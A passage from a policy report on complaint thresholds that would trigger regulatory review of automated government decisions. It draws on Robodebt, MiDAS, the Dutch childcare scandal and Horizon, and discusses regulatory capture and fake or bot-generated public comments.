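| 90 | Hold a full review with outside experts | Practically never | 83% | 0.01% |

At a false alarm rate of 9.2%, full reviews at $100,000 each would cost an average of $9,200 per system per year, while sample checks at $2,000 each would cost $184. When just 1% of the people harmed complain, the first grade's low threshold gives the regulator a 47% chance of looking into the fault, compared with 2.5% under a single threshold of 75.

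The sample check can also make up for the small number of complaints. If 59 people complain and the fault harmed ten of them, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one of the ten, and will include three or four on average. One wrong decision could be an isolated mistake, but three with the same error would be a good reason to examine the system without waiting for 75 complaints.

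Heese interprets this kind of rule as a mandate, where stronger support gives an official a wider choice of actions. For a trigger, it would be safer if more signatures widened only the review. A large number of complaints is evidence that a fault is widespread, but it is weak evidence of how badly each person suffered. Sixty people who lost their homes may have a stronger case for a full review than 600 whose payments came a week late. The law could let the regulator move up a grade when the sample check finds severe harm.

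An agency may also treat its answer at the first grade as final, so complaints should keep counting towards the next grade after the agency has replied.

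## Would a threshold have caught past failures of automated decisions?

Four well-documented failures are Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon software. In each case, people had probably made 100 complaints years before the authorities accepted the fault. But in two of the four, an ombudsman investigated and the practice continued anyway. Most of the cases involved simple automation or faulty software, not machine learning.

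No AI failure from 2025 or 2026 seems to have public complaint figures with dates. OpenAI, for example, doesn't appear to have published how many users objected to the GPT-4o update.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. The department asked people to explain the difference, and billed them if they didn't. The hypothetical benefits agency has much the same fault.

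Sheehy and Ng call Robodebt an AI system in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, but their definition is broad enough to include programs that apply simple fixed rules, and Robodebt's averaging was division that a clerk could do by hand.

Automation changed the scale of the checks. According to Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the department used to investigate about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches it found each year, but it expected to carry out about 783,000 checks in 2016–17. It saved labour by no longer asking employers for records, so people had to find payslips from as long ago as 2010. Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751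 million from 381,000 of them.

The full rollout of Robodebt began in September 2016. In October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, was already receiving enough complaints about the scheme to track it as a separate issue, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in it. Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, counts 241 complaints from November to January. The Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017) put the total at 331 by the end of March.

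The tenth complaint therefore probably came in October 2016, within weeks of the rollout. The hundredth would have come around December 8 if the 241 complaints had arrived evenly, but late December is more likely because complaints almost tripled during that month. The uncounted complaints from September and October could move the estimated date earlier.

One percent of the people affected would have been about 4,330, and the Ombudsman received far fewer complaints than that. Nobody knew at the time that 433,000 people were affected, but a number officials did have gives a similar result. The department sent automated debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, so 1% would have been 1,266, about five times the number of complaints the Ombudsman had received by the end of January. The department also received complaints directly, but it told the Ombudsman that they amounted to less than 1% of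 the letters it had sent.

Appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could cancel a debt, came in even more slowly. YourLifeChoices, an Australian news site, reports that 450 people made a first appeal between July 2016 and March 2018, or about 0.1% of everyone affected. The hundredth appeal probably came in the first half of 2017, an estimate based on two figures. Green Left's *One-third of Centrelink debt cases overturned* (2017) counted 2,699 appeals about benefit debts of all kinds since March 2016, and The Guardian's *Centrelink debt appeal outcomes, March 2016 to March 2017* (2017) cites the department's figure that about 4% of such appeals concerned data matching.

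### What officials did with the complaints

On December 20, 2016, the Ombudsman gave the department advance notice of an investigation. A threshold of 100 complaints would therefore have started a review at about the time the Ombudsman chose to start one.

The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. Glenn's report in April criticised how the department had treated people, for example by leaving the number of the helpline that could deal with the debts out of its letters. But Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had, and didn't question whether averaging was legal. The scheme resumed. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, later concluded that Glenn's report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

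Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Ombudsman received this advice during the investigation, but the Royal Commission found that the accompanying explanation of why it no longer applied was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, though it did not have enough admissible evidence to support a prosecution.

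On January 4, 2017, the department's acting head asked what authority it had for averaging. Two days later a colleague replied that averaging was "at least in the policy" and that lawyers had started to look at the legislation.

On March 8, 2017, before Glenn's report appeared, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five rulings that the scheme was unlawful. In a speech published by the Department of Social Services as *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten said the Royal Commission had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging. Shorten was attacking the previous government, but Beach also refers to "numerous decisions" against averaging that the government received while it kept the scheme going.

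The department didn't appeal Carney's rulings or change its method. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that an appeal would have made the cases public, whereas the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. According to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, the tribunal asked in early 2017 for a written argument that the debts were lawful but got no legal basis for them.

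The government ended the scheme in November 2019, almost three years after the estimated date of the hundredth complaint and two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging didn't comply with the law. It later promised to refund the money. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement requiring the government to pay A$112 million on top of the refunds, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation.

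### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of unemployment fraud in October 2013, and until August 2015 the system decided many cases without any human involvement. In a method much like Robodebt's, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over three months and treat the result as income the person had hidden. It also sent people a short questionnaire, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply within about ten days. The usual penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

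The state falsely accused about 40,000 people. In April 2015 several claimants, a trade union and a legal centre sued the agency, which stopped the fully automated decisions that August. In December 2016 the agency reported that 93% of the 22,427 automated findings it had reviewed were wrong.

There seems to be no public record of how many people had complained by each date. But 40,000 accusations in 22 months is about 1,800 a month. If 1% of the people accused had appealed, there would have been about 18 appeals a month. Allowing for some delay, the tenth appeal would have come in late 2013 and the hundredth in spring 2014. On the same assumption, appeals would have reached 1% of everyone affected only around August 2015, when the practice was already ending. A higher appeal rate would make all three dates earlier.

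### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs. For years it demanded back a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, and treated many of the parents as fraudsters. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and it later recognised around 40,000 victims.

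This is the only one of the four cases that involved machine learning. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. But officials decided to reclaim the money, and the harshest part of the policy was their all-or-nothing reading of the law.

In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Some of them objected that year, so the tenth complaint probably dates from 2014. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had treated 232 of these families too harshly, and recommended an apology and compensation. Some of the 232 may not have complained themselves, but at least 100 families had probably objected by then. Even if all 232 had complained, they would have been less than 1% of the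 parents affected, which is 260 on the first official estimate and about 400 on the later one.

The authority kept defending its approach after the Ombudsman's report. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had accepted the all-or-nothing reading and didn't abandon it until October 2019. If a petition had forced a regulator to review the policy in 2015, the regulator might therefore have found it harsh but lawful. In November 2019 an independent committee found that officials had been biased against the Eindhoven parents, and the government accepted that it had wronged them. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

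### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the Post Office began installing accounting software called Horizon in its branches. Errors in the software made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office told subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, to make up the difference and prosecuted hundreds of them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, including some brought by other authorities.

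The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof, much as an official might pass on a program's recommendation, although Horizon made no decisions.

Some subpostmasters reported unexplained losses soon after the rollout, but only to the Post Office. In May 2009 Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, and others formed a campaign group later that year. The tenth person had therefore complained by 2009, and probably years earlier. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate, and about 150 people applied to a complaints scheme that opened in August 2013, so the hundredth complaint came in 2013 or earlier. A public inquiry estimated in 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, so 1% of those affected is also about 100.

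The Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015 and went on defending Horizon until December 2019, when the High Court found that errors in the software had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

### When each threshold would have been reached

The threshold dates below are estimates. The Horizon dates are the latest likely ones, and the MiDAS dates are based on the assumption that 1% of the people accused appealed.

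| Failure | 10 people | 100 people | 1% of those affected | Authorities or a court accepted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | October 2016 | December 2016 | Probably never | November 2019 |
| MiDAS | Late 2013 | Spring 2014 | About August 2015 | December 2016 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 | Between 2014 and 2017 | After August 2017 | November 2019 |
| Horizon | 2009 | 2013 | 2013 | December 2019 |

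A fixed number worked much better than a percentage in the larger failures. Robodebt harmed over 40 times as many people as Horizon, so a threshold of 1% of those affected would have required over 40 times as many people to trigger a review. Nobody could have applied a percentage threshold at the time anyway, because the number of people harmed usually becomes known only after an inquiry or a court case.

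Robodebt's complaint rate was also well below the rates in the worked example. The 241 complaints by the end of January 2017 equalled about 0.2% of the number of people who received automated debt notices in 2016. At that rate, a fault that harmed 1,000 people would produce two complaints. The true rate was higher, because people usually complain to the department before they go to the Ombudsman, but nobody knows by how much.

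### Why early complaints didn't add up

Many people didn't know a machine had made the decision. Sheehy and Ng note that people who received Robodebt letters assumed officials had calculated and checked the debts, and so believed they were correct. In Michigan, many people never saw the accusation because the agency had sent it to an online account they no longer used.

Many subpostmasters, by contrast, suspected the software from the beginning, but when they called the Post Office's helpline, staff told them nobody else was having problems. They had no easy way to find out that this was false. A trigger therefore also needs a way for affected people to learn about one another.

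Others kept quiet out of fear. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to get the Post Office to drop a theft charge, and many more paid the missing money themselves to avoid prosecution. In Michigan, someone who lost an appeal still faced the fourfold penalty. People caught up in Robodebt weren't usually threatened with prosecution, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the shame of people who felt the government had branded them "welfare cheats". A trigger that lets people sign without revealing their names to the agency, like the British rule on consulting employees, would have reduced some of these fears.

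Other complaints disappeared because the authority settled them one at a time. In November 2016 the Australian department's lawyers advised cancelling a debt of A$2,495 instead of defending it at the tribunal's second level, where decisions are public. They wrote that the case might raise the averaging method, and that a defence would cost more than the debt. The cancellation gave the person who had appealed everything they wanted but did nothing for others with the same problem.

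The department also failed to record many complaints. Glenn describes "Ms M", who contacted it at least eight times in three months about a debt of A$533. The department had no record of two of those calls. Another woman, "Ms C", emailed a minister to say that she had lost a job because of the stress of a A$4,386 debt and had thought about suicide. The department apparently didn't count her email as a complaint, although it later cut the debt to A$508. Glenn suggests that the official complaint count was low partly because staff often corrected a debt without recording a complaint. A trigger that relied on the department's own count would have missed these people, so a regulator would need to count requests for reassessment as well.

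Even people who know about a case may not act. The 2021 settlement covered about 648,000 people, of whom about 202,000 would get no money and lose the right to sue. Only 680 people filed objections, and some may not have meant to object. Most of the 202,000 probably had weak claims, as the court thought, but the low response is another reason against a 1% threshold.

### Would a review have made a difference?

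A trigger can help only if nobody with the power to intervene is already looking. MiDAS is the clearest example, because no outside body seems to have examined its fraud findings in its first year, although the US Department of Labor oversees state unemployment programmes. If the hundredth appeal had started a six-month federal review in April 2014, and Michigan had stopped the automated findings when the review ended, the state would have made about 18,000 fewer accusations, at the average rate of 1,800 a month. This estimate assumes that the review would have found the fault and that the state would have acted on it, and a trigger can't guarantee either.

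Horizon's first decade also fits, because the Post Office handled complaints about its own software and prosecuted the people who complained, while no independent regulator was responsible for examining the evidence. In 2010 the campaign's founder, Alan Bates, wrote to the minister responsible, who replied that the government kept an arm's-length relationship with the Post Office. A mandatory trigger would have ruled out that answer. By 2013, however, a trigger would have added little, because the Post Office had already hired investigators and was resisting their findings.

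In the Robodebt and Dutch cases, an ombudsman investigated and reported while officials could still have stopped the practice, but they continued it. The Royal Commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also lists the tribunal, the privacy regulator and the office that coordinates government legal work among the checks that failed to hinder Robodebt. Collecting more signatures to trigger a review would not have made officials more honest with the Ombudsman.

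A better-designed trigger might still have helped in Australia. Newspapers were questioning the legality of averaging by early January 2017, so a petition could have raised it too. If the law had required the reviewer to make a finding on each alleged fault, as the Maine court required for the safety of smart meters, Glenn could not have left the legal question open, but would still have depended on officials for the legal advice.

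A threshold could also count tribunal rulings instead of complaints. Ten rulings against the same method are much stronger evidence than 100 complaints. Robodebt probably passed ten during 2017, since the tribunal had set aside 141 debts by March 2018. Some of those decisions may have had other grounds, such as hardship, so the 2017 date is also an estimate.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that would make such a count easier. It recommended publishing significant first-level tribunal decisions, creating a system to bring them to the attention of senior officials, and giving departments a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that agencies say on their websites when they use automated decisions. None of its 57 recommendations sets a numerical trigger.

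### Choosing known disasters

All four cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often the same thresholds would start a review of a system that works properly. Australia's figures suggest that 100 complaints would be far too low for a large benefits programme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What we do* records 849 complaint issues about debts and automated data matching in 2016–17, but also 1,301 about the age pension and 1,842 about the disability pension. These figures count issues, not people, and each programme covers many kinds of decision. Still, an annual threshold of 100 would have triggered a review of all three.

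In July 2016, two months before the full rollout of Robodebt, the Ombudsman's office was receiving about 100 complaints and enquiries about benefits every four days. Robodebt stood out only once the office recorded complaints about it separately. Even then, the office had no record of how many complaints an accurate debt-collection system would attract, and it would have needed that number to set a threshold that avoided false alarms.

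## Who could capture the trigger, and what protects it?

Australia's benefits department and the British Post Office both received early complaints and had reasons to ignore them. A minority trigger would make such complaints harder to ignore, but it would also give companies, competitors and campaign groups a new way to influence a regulator.

### How a trigger can counter regulatory capture

*Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the theory of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that state power is a potential resource or threat to every industry. Companies therefore have good reason to spend money on influencing their regulator, while any one member of the public has very little reason to. Scholars disagree about how far this goes. Some come close to treating all legislation as wasteful, while others think the influence of interest groups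 is greatly exaggerated (Wansley 2019).

Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that capture is hard to prevent because the conditions that encourage it also encourage good regulation. An inspector who deals with the same company for years can settle problems cooperatively, but also has more chances to make friends there or take bribes. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion reduces the risk of capture, but also reduces useful cooperation.

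They model a captured regulator as one that gives some weight to the company's interests as well as the public's. Suppose a company is breaking the rules. If the regulator punishes it, the company and the public each get a payoff of 2. If the regulator looks away, the company gets 4 and the public gets 1. A regulator that gives the company's interests a weight of α and the public's a weight of 1 − α values punishment at 2 and looking away at (1 − α) × 1 + α × 4, or 1 + 3α. It prefers to look away when α is more than one third, so in this example a regulator can let the company off even if it still cares mostly about the public.

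Their remedy, which they call tripartism, would make a public interest group a full third party alongside the regulator and the company. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. Their simplest example was workplace safety, where they wrote that most Australian states had recently moved towards letting elected safety representatives accompany inspectors, receive the inspectors' reports, and take enforcement action if the inspectors wouldn't.

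A minority trigger is a much weaker version of this idea, since signatories can't prosecute anyone or join the negotiations. But a regulator close to an industry can quietly drop a complaint, whereas it could end up in court for refusing a review that the law requires. Suppose the regulator now loses one point, through legal trouble or embarrassment, if it looks away. In the example, it would then look away only if α were above two thirds. A captured regulator could still open the review and do it badly, so the trigger protects better against inaction than against a superficial investigation.

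This is all theory, as Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) acknowledges. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that giving interest groups a formal role works only in narrow conditions, which include a local issue and groups willing to cooperate. A dispute over a national benefits system may meet neither condition, though a trigger requires less of the groups because they don't have to agree on anything with the company.

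### Who guards the groups?

Companies can capture public interest groups too, and a supervisor appointed to watch each group would also need supervising. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for its place. They borrowed the idea from economics, where a company without competitors may still keep its prices low if a rival could easily enter the market. Likewise, a group that made a cosy deal with a company would risk being replaced by another group, provided that many groups could see the terms of the deal.

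*Tripartism* describes an Australian consumer federation that, in the early 1980s, had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It relied on the standards body to warn it when another committee needed a consumer representative. The body had reason to do so, because the federation would probably have learned later of any failure to warn it and caused political trouble.

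If anyone can use a trigger by collecting signatures, one captured group can't stop others from using it. If one charity refuses to act because it depends on a company's donations, another can start a petition. The UK's super-complaints are less open, because only eligible organisations can make them.

*Responsive regulation and developing economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) later proposed arranging the guardians in a circle instead of a hierarchy with the state at the top. It also noted that developing countries mostly have fewer campaign groups to take part. Refused claimants usually have neither power nor information. Ayres and Braithwaite thought tripartism would fail even in rich countries if the weaker side was in that position, and they wanted the state to pay for technical advisers.

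### How organised interests could use a trigger

A company that sells benefits software could pay for a petition against a competitor's product, hoping that agencies would put off buying it until the review ended. But a competitor may also be the first to notice a real fault in an AI product. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly suggest that car rental firms might be suitable guardians of car quality, and that flour millers might be the best-informed group to challenge an arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. It would make more sense to judge the petition's evidence than the petitioner's motive, and to let the system run during the review so that competitors gain less from delay.

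Heavy use of a complaint system can crowd out the people it is meant for. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). The bureau says complaints about credit reports rose from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. It blames credit repair firms that file complaints as part of their business, social media influencers, and AI tools that act on people's behalf, among other causes. It says abuse of the system delays legitimate complaints.

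However, many of the complaints seem to have had some substance. The three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, up from 1.3 million in 2024, and reported correcting or deleting more inaccurate entries than before. These figures are rough because companies have used the "relief" category inconsistently. Still, a regulator that treated the whole increase as abuse would probably miss many real errors.

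A company could also exhaust a regulator's staff on purpose by organising petitions against systems that work well. If a full review costs $100,000, as in the earlier calculation, 20 such petitions would cost $2 million. Checking a sample of complaints first would limit the damage.

A company could also try to keep a petition below the threshold. An employer might hint that signing will affect next month's shifts, or an agency might settle with the most active claimants if they withdraw. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens, and people who give in to pressure are unlikely to report it.

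A company may not need to pressure anyone if it can get the regulator to make complaining harder. In February 2026 the CFPB added warnings to its complaint website and began requiring people to attest that their complaints were true. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the three credit bureaus and industry trade groups influenced the changes. The law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* that one new notice largely matches a trade group's suggestion. The CFPB now tells people to take an error to the credit bureau first. Consumer advocates at the NCLC called the statements people must accept "onerous and legally dubious" in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026).

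In August the CFPB said it would also stop publishing the text of complaints, on the grounds that the information was one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Some of these measures address real abuse, but they also make it harder for people with the same problem to complain or find one another. The companies that people complain about helped shape the measures.

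### The false comments of 2017

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The FCC received about 22 million comments on the repeal. The New York attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

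A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. That is about 50 cents each. The group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the contractors made up the responses, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. One copied the names and contact details of about 1.4 million people from a data breach, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*.

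On the other side, more than 9.3 million comments in favour of the net neutrality rules used invented identities, and a 19-year-old college student sent most of them with automated software.

Three of the industry's contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. A sponsor can therefore benefit from false signatures without ordering them. If the law punished sponsors only for deliberate fraud, they could still hire careless contractors without penalty.

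The number of FCC comments had no legal force. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Under a trigger, the number of signatures would matter legally, and organisers would need far fewer of them. At 50 cents each, 1,000 fake signatures would cost $500.

### Recent AI and bot campaigns

The blog Schneier on Security (2021) noted that investigators detected the net neutrality fraud because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce genuine-looking comments on the same scale.

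In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, Southern California's main air pollution agency, considered rules that would charge fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set targets for electric ones. Its board usually receives fewer than a handful of comments on a proposal, but more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times investigated the campaign in a story that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

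The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to tell how common false comments were. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who hadn't agreed to a message could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* also describes the agency's checks as inconclusive.

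CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. It isn't clear how the campaign used AI. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but its members also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and the consultant who ran the campaign, Matt Klink, said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

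Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules, but that doesn't prove the gas company funded it. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state and local politicians asked in March for an investigation.

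Officials elsewhere have had similar experiences. In North Carolina, people denied sending messages submitted through CiviClick about gas projects, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in some American communities have also received large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy.

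A larger British case may not have required AI. In October 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and vaping proposals, and its health department flagged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Almost all of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four out of five of the remaining respondents supported them. Excluding the flagged responses therefore reversed the result, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

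Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and that all but two answered just three questions. The researchers couldn't verify the department's method or identify the sender. The department ignored the flagged responses and the ban went ahead.

False opposition like this would not block a minority trigger, because nobody counts signatures against a review. But a company could add obvious fakes to a petition against itself, hoping the regulator would throw out the whole thing. Removing the false signatures and counting the rest, as the British department did, would be safer. Even if 95% of the 20,000 comments in California were false, about 1,000 genuine ones would remain, enough to reach the threshold in the benefits example.

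### Real people and invented people

A trigger should depend on how many real people agree with the petition, regardless of who or what wrote the text. If a refused claimant asks a chatbot to write a complaint, it still comes from a real person about a real refusal. If a program invents a claimant or uses a real person's name without permission, the signature is false, however well the complaint is written. Rejecting text that looks AI-generated would punish people who need help with writing, and a forger could evade the test by having each message rewritten.

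Real people can also take part in a misleading campaign. A study of an Australian government consultation on vaping found that 26% of submissions from individual e-cigarette users contained template text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry (reported in Davey, 2023, *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*). Many of the senders may well have agreed with the text, but the campaign bypassed the requirement to declare conflicts of interest. Telling readers who wrote the template would have corrected the false impression without silencing real people, as deleting their submissions would have done.

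Critics can also dismiss genuine opposition as fake. An opinion piece in The Critic argues that 18,480 responses to a European consultation on vaping taxes is not a suspicious number, since the taxes would affect tens of millions of people. For comparison, an EU consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million responses in 2018.

AI agents make consent harder to judge. Someone who tells an agent to "deal with my benefit refusal" may not realise that it has signed a petition for them. The law could require signers to approve each petition themselves, preferably at the time of signing, because the California agency's experience suggests that many listed signers, whether or not they are real people, won't answer a message sent afterwards.

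### What each defence stops, and whom it shuts out

| Defence | What it stops | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Invented people and duplicate signatures | People without a phone, documents or a fixed address |
| Proof of being affected | Hired signers with no connection to the system | People who don't know that AI was involved, and outside supporters |
| Evidence requirements | Baseless campaigns | People who can't get the records |
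| Deposits or costs | Casual and frivolous petitions | People with little money |
| Limits on repeat petitions | Campaigns to exhaust staff | People harmed after the first petition |
| Support across regions or groups | Petitions by one local faction | People harmed by a local fault or a fault that affects one group |
| Disclosure of funders | Hidden sponsorship | Donors who fear retaliation |
| Independent screening body | Companies or regulators rejecting petitions for their own benefit | Nobody directly, though slow screening hurts people who need a quick answer |

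The CFPB now makes people who open an online account verify an email address and a mobile number, and it plans to check postal addresses. A phone check would have made the student's millions of comments much harder to send, but it excludes people without a phone of their own. Names and addresses are weak proof of identity, since the 1.4 million people in the stolen records were real. According to Cooley, trade groups have also suggested restricting complaints from the same internet address. That could block people who share a library computer, and a professional campaign could avoid the restriction by using many addresses.

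Sanchez calls a ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, because voters are registered and each vote counts once. A benefits agency's list of decisions could serve the same purpose as an electoral roll, and would include claimants who can't vote. If every refusal letter carried a one-time code, an independent body could check signatures without asking for a phone number or passport. The code would also prove that the system had affected the signer. Of the eight defences, this version of the first two probably gives the most protection for the least exclusion. It works less well for job applicants who never get a letter, or people who use a chatbot without an account.

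Letting only affected people sign requests would exclude relatives of someone who has died and outsiders who want to help a small group, such as the villagers of Jangjeom in South Korea. Charities could make requests for such groups, but they shouldn't be able to simply declare how many people they represent. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government's website regulations.gov could claim to represent up to 999,999 people. When Marcum and Haddad tested this (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026), one proposal's total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The press had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal when the true number was about 164,000.

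Evidence requirements are useful if claimants can meet them with what they already have, such as refusal letters containing the same mistake. A regulator can check the letters against the agency's records to detect forgeries. Requiring claimants to provide the software's error rate would exclude almost everyone except the agency and perhaps a competitor.

Requiring deposits would favour people with money. If 1,000 claimants each had to put up $10, the total would be $10,000. That is less than 0.3% of what the broadband group spent on its campaign, but $10 is a lot to somebody who has just lost a benefit. Refunding the deposit would help only those who could pay it in the first place. Charging organisers for proven fraud after the review would deter abuse without requiring money from honest signers.

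Limits on repeat petitions could have stopped the copied complaints in Maine that a utility's lawyer called an abuse. But a company could exploit a simple one-year ban on repeats by arranging a weak petition against itself, which would use up the claimants' only chance for a year. So the limit should apply only to petitions that allege the same fault on the same evidence, and a petition that failed at screening shouldn't count against later ones.

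Requiring support from several regions, as the seven-state rule for European citizens' initiatives does, does little to prevent forgery, because a forger can give an invented signer any address. The requirement mainly obstructs people with a local problem. Requiring support from several social groups would similarly obstruct people harmed by a fault that affects only one group.

Disclosure rules exclude few people, but they rely on honesty and enforcement. In the British smoking and vaping consultation, 307 respondents disclosed links with the tobacco industry, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament, but the person behind the bots remained unknown. A rule could require organisers to name anyone who gave them more than, say, $1,000, so a claimant who only pays for photocopies would have nothing to report. The regulator could still review a petition funded by a competitor,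 but signers and journalists would know who had funded it.

Screening also needs protection from the companies that people complain about. The CFPB lets companies return some complaints without a substantive answer, such as those from unauthorised third parties, and is considering a category for users who appear to be abusing the process. The company with the most complaints would have the strongest reason to use that category. For an AI trigger, an independent body should decide which complaints to screen out and publish its reasons, so that other groups can challenge a bad refusal. South Korea's audit requests show that independence isn't enough by itself.

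### Why raising the threshold is a poor defence

Requiring more signatures to prevent capture would most hurt people who don't know one another. CiviClick's figures of more than 20,000 messages from a database of over half a million people imply a response rate of about 4%, or less if some messages were false. If organisers contacted all 20,000 refused claimants and 4% signed a petition, it would have 800 signatures, enough to meet a threshold of 500 but not one of 1,000. If they could reach only the 3,000 people the system had wronged, they would get 120 signatures at the same rate.

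If the threshold rose from 1,000 to 10,000 signatures, an organisation with half a million contacts could still reach it with the same mailing. Forging the signatures at the price of the 2017 fakes would cost $5,000 instead of $500. A legal campaign that paid collectors $10 a signature would need another $90,000, which a large company could easily afford. But the claimants could reach 10,000 only if half of all the people who were refused signed, including thousands who were refused correctly.

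Wansley describes business associations as wealthy groups that deal with regulators repeatedly. Such groups can also reuse their staff, lawyers and mailing lists for the next petition, whereas refused claimants have to start from nothing and may never organise a second one.

Checking signatures would be a better response to fraud than requiring more signatures. If one signature in ten is false, a random check of 50 has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one fake, and would find five on average. The check would work best with codes that the screening body can match to the agency's records, because then it wouldn't depend on signers answering an email.

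## How would a full procedure for AI decisions work?

No government seems to have created a complete procedure of this kind for AI. The one below combines parts of existing laws with recent academic proposals. The hypothetical benefits agency illustrates each step, from the refusal letter to the payment of people who never complained.

### What scholars have proposed

Many laws let individuals contest an automated decision about themselves. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, argue that groups should have a similar right. If a large percentage of the people affected by a system contested it, regulators could require a new risk assessment, changes to the system and notice to the authorities. At a particularly high level of contestation, regulators could recall the system. Kaminski and Malgieri don't specify either level. They also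 warn that a lack of challenges doesn't show that a system is sound, because the people it harms may be unable to object.

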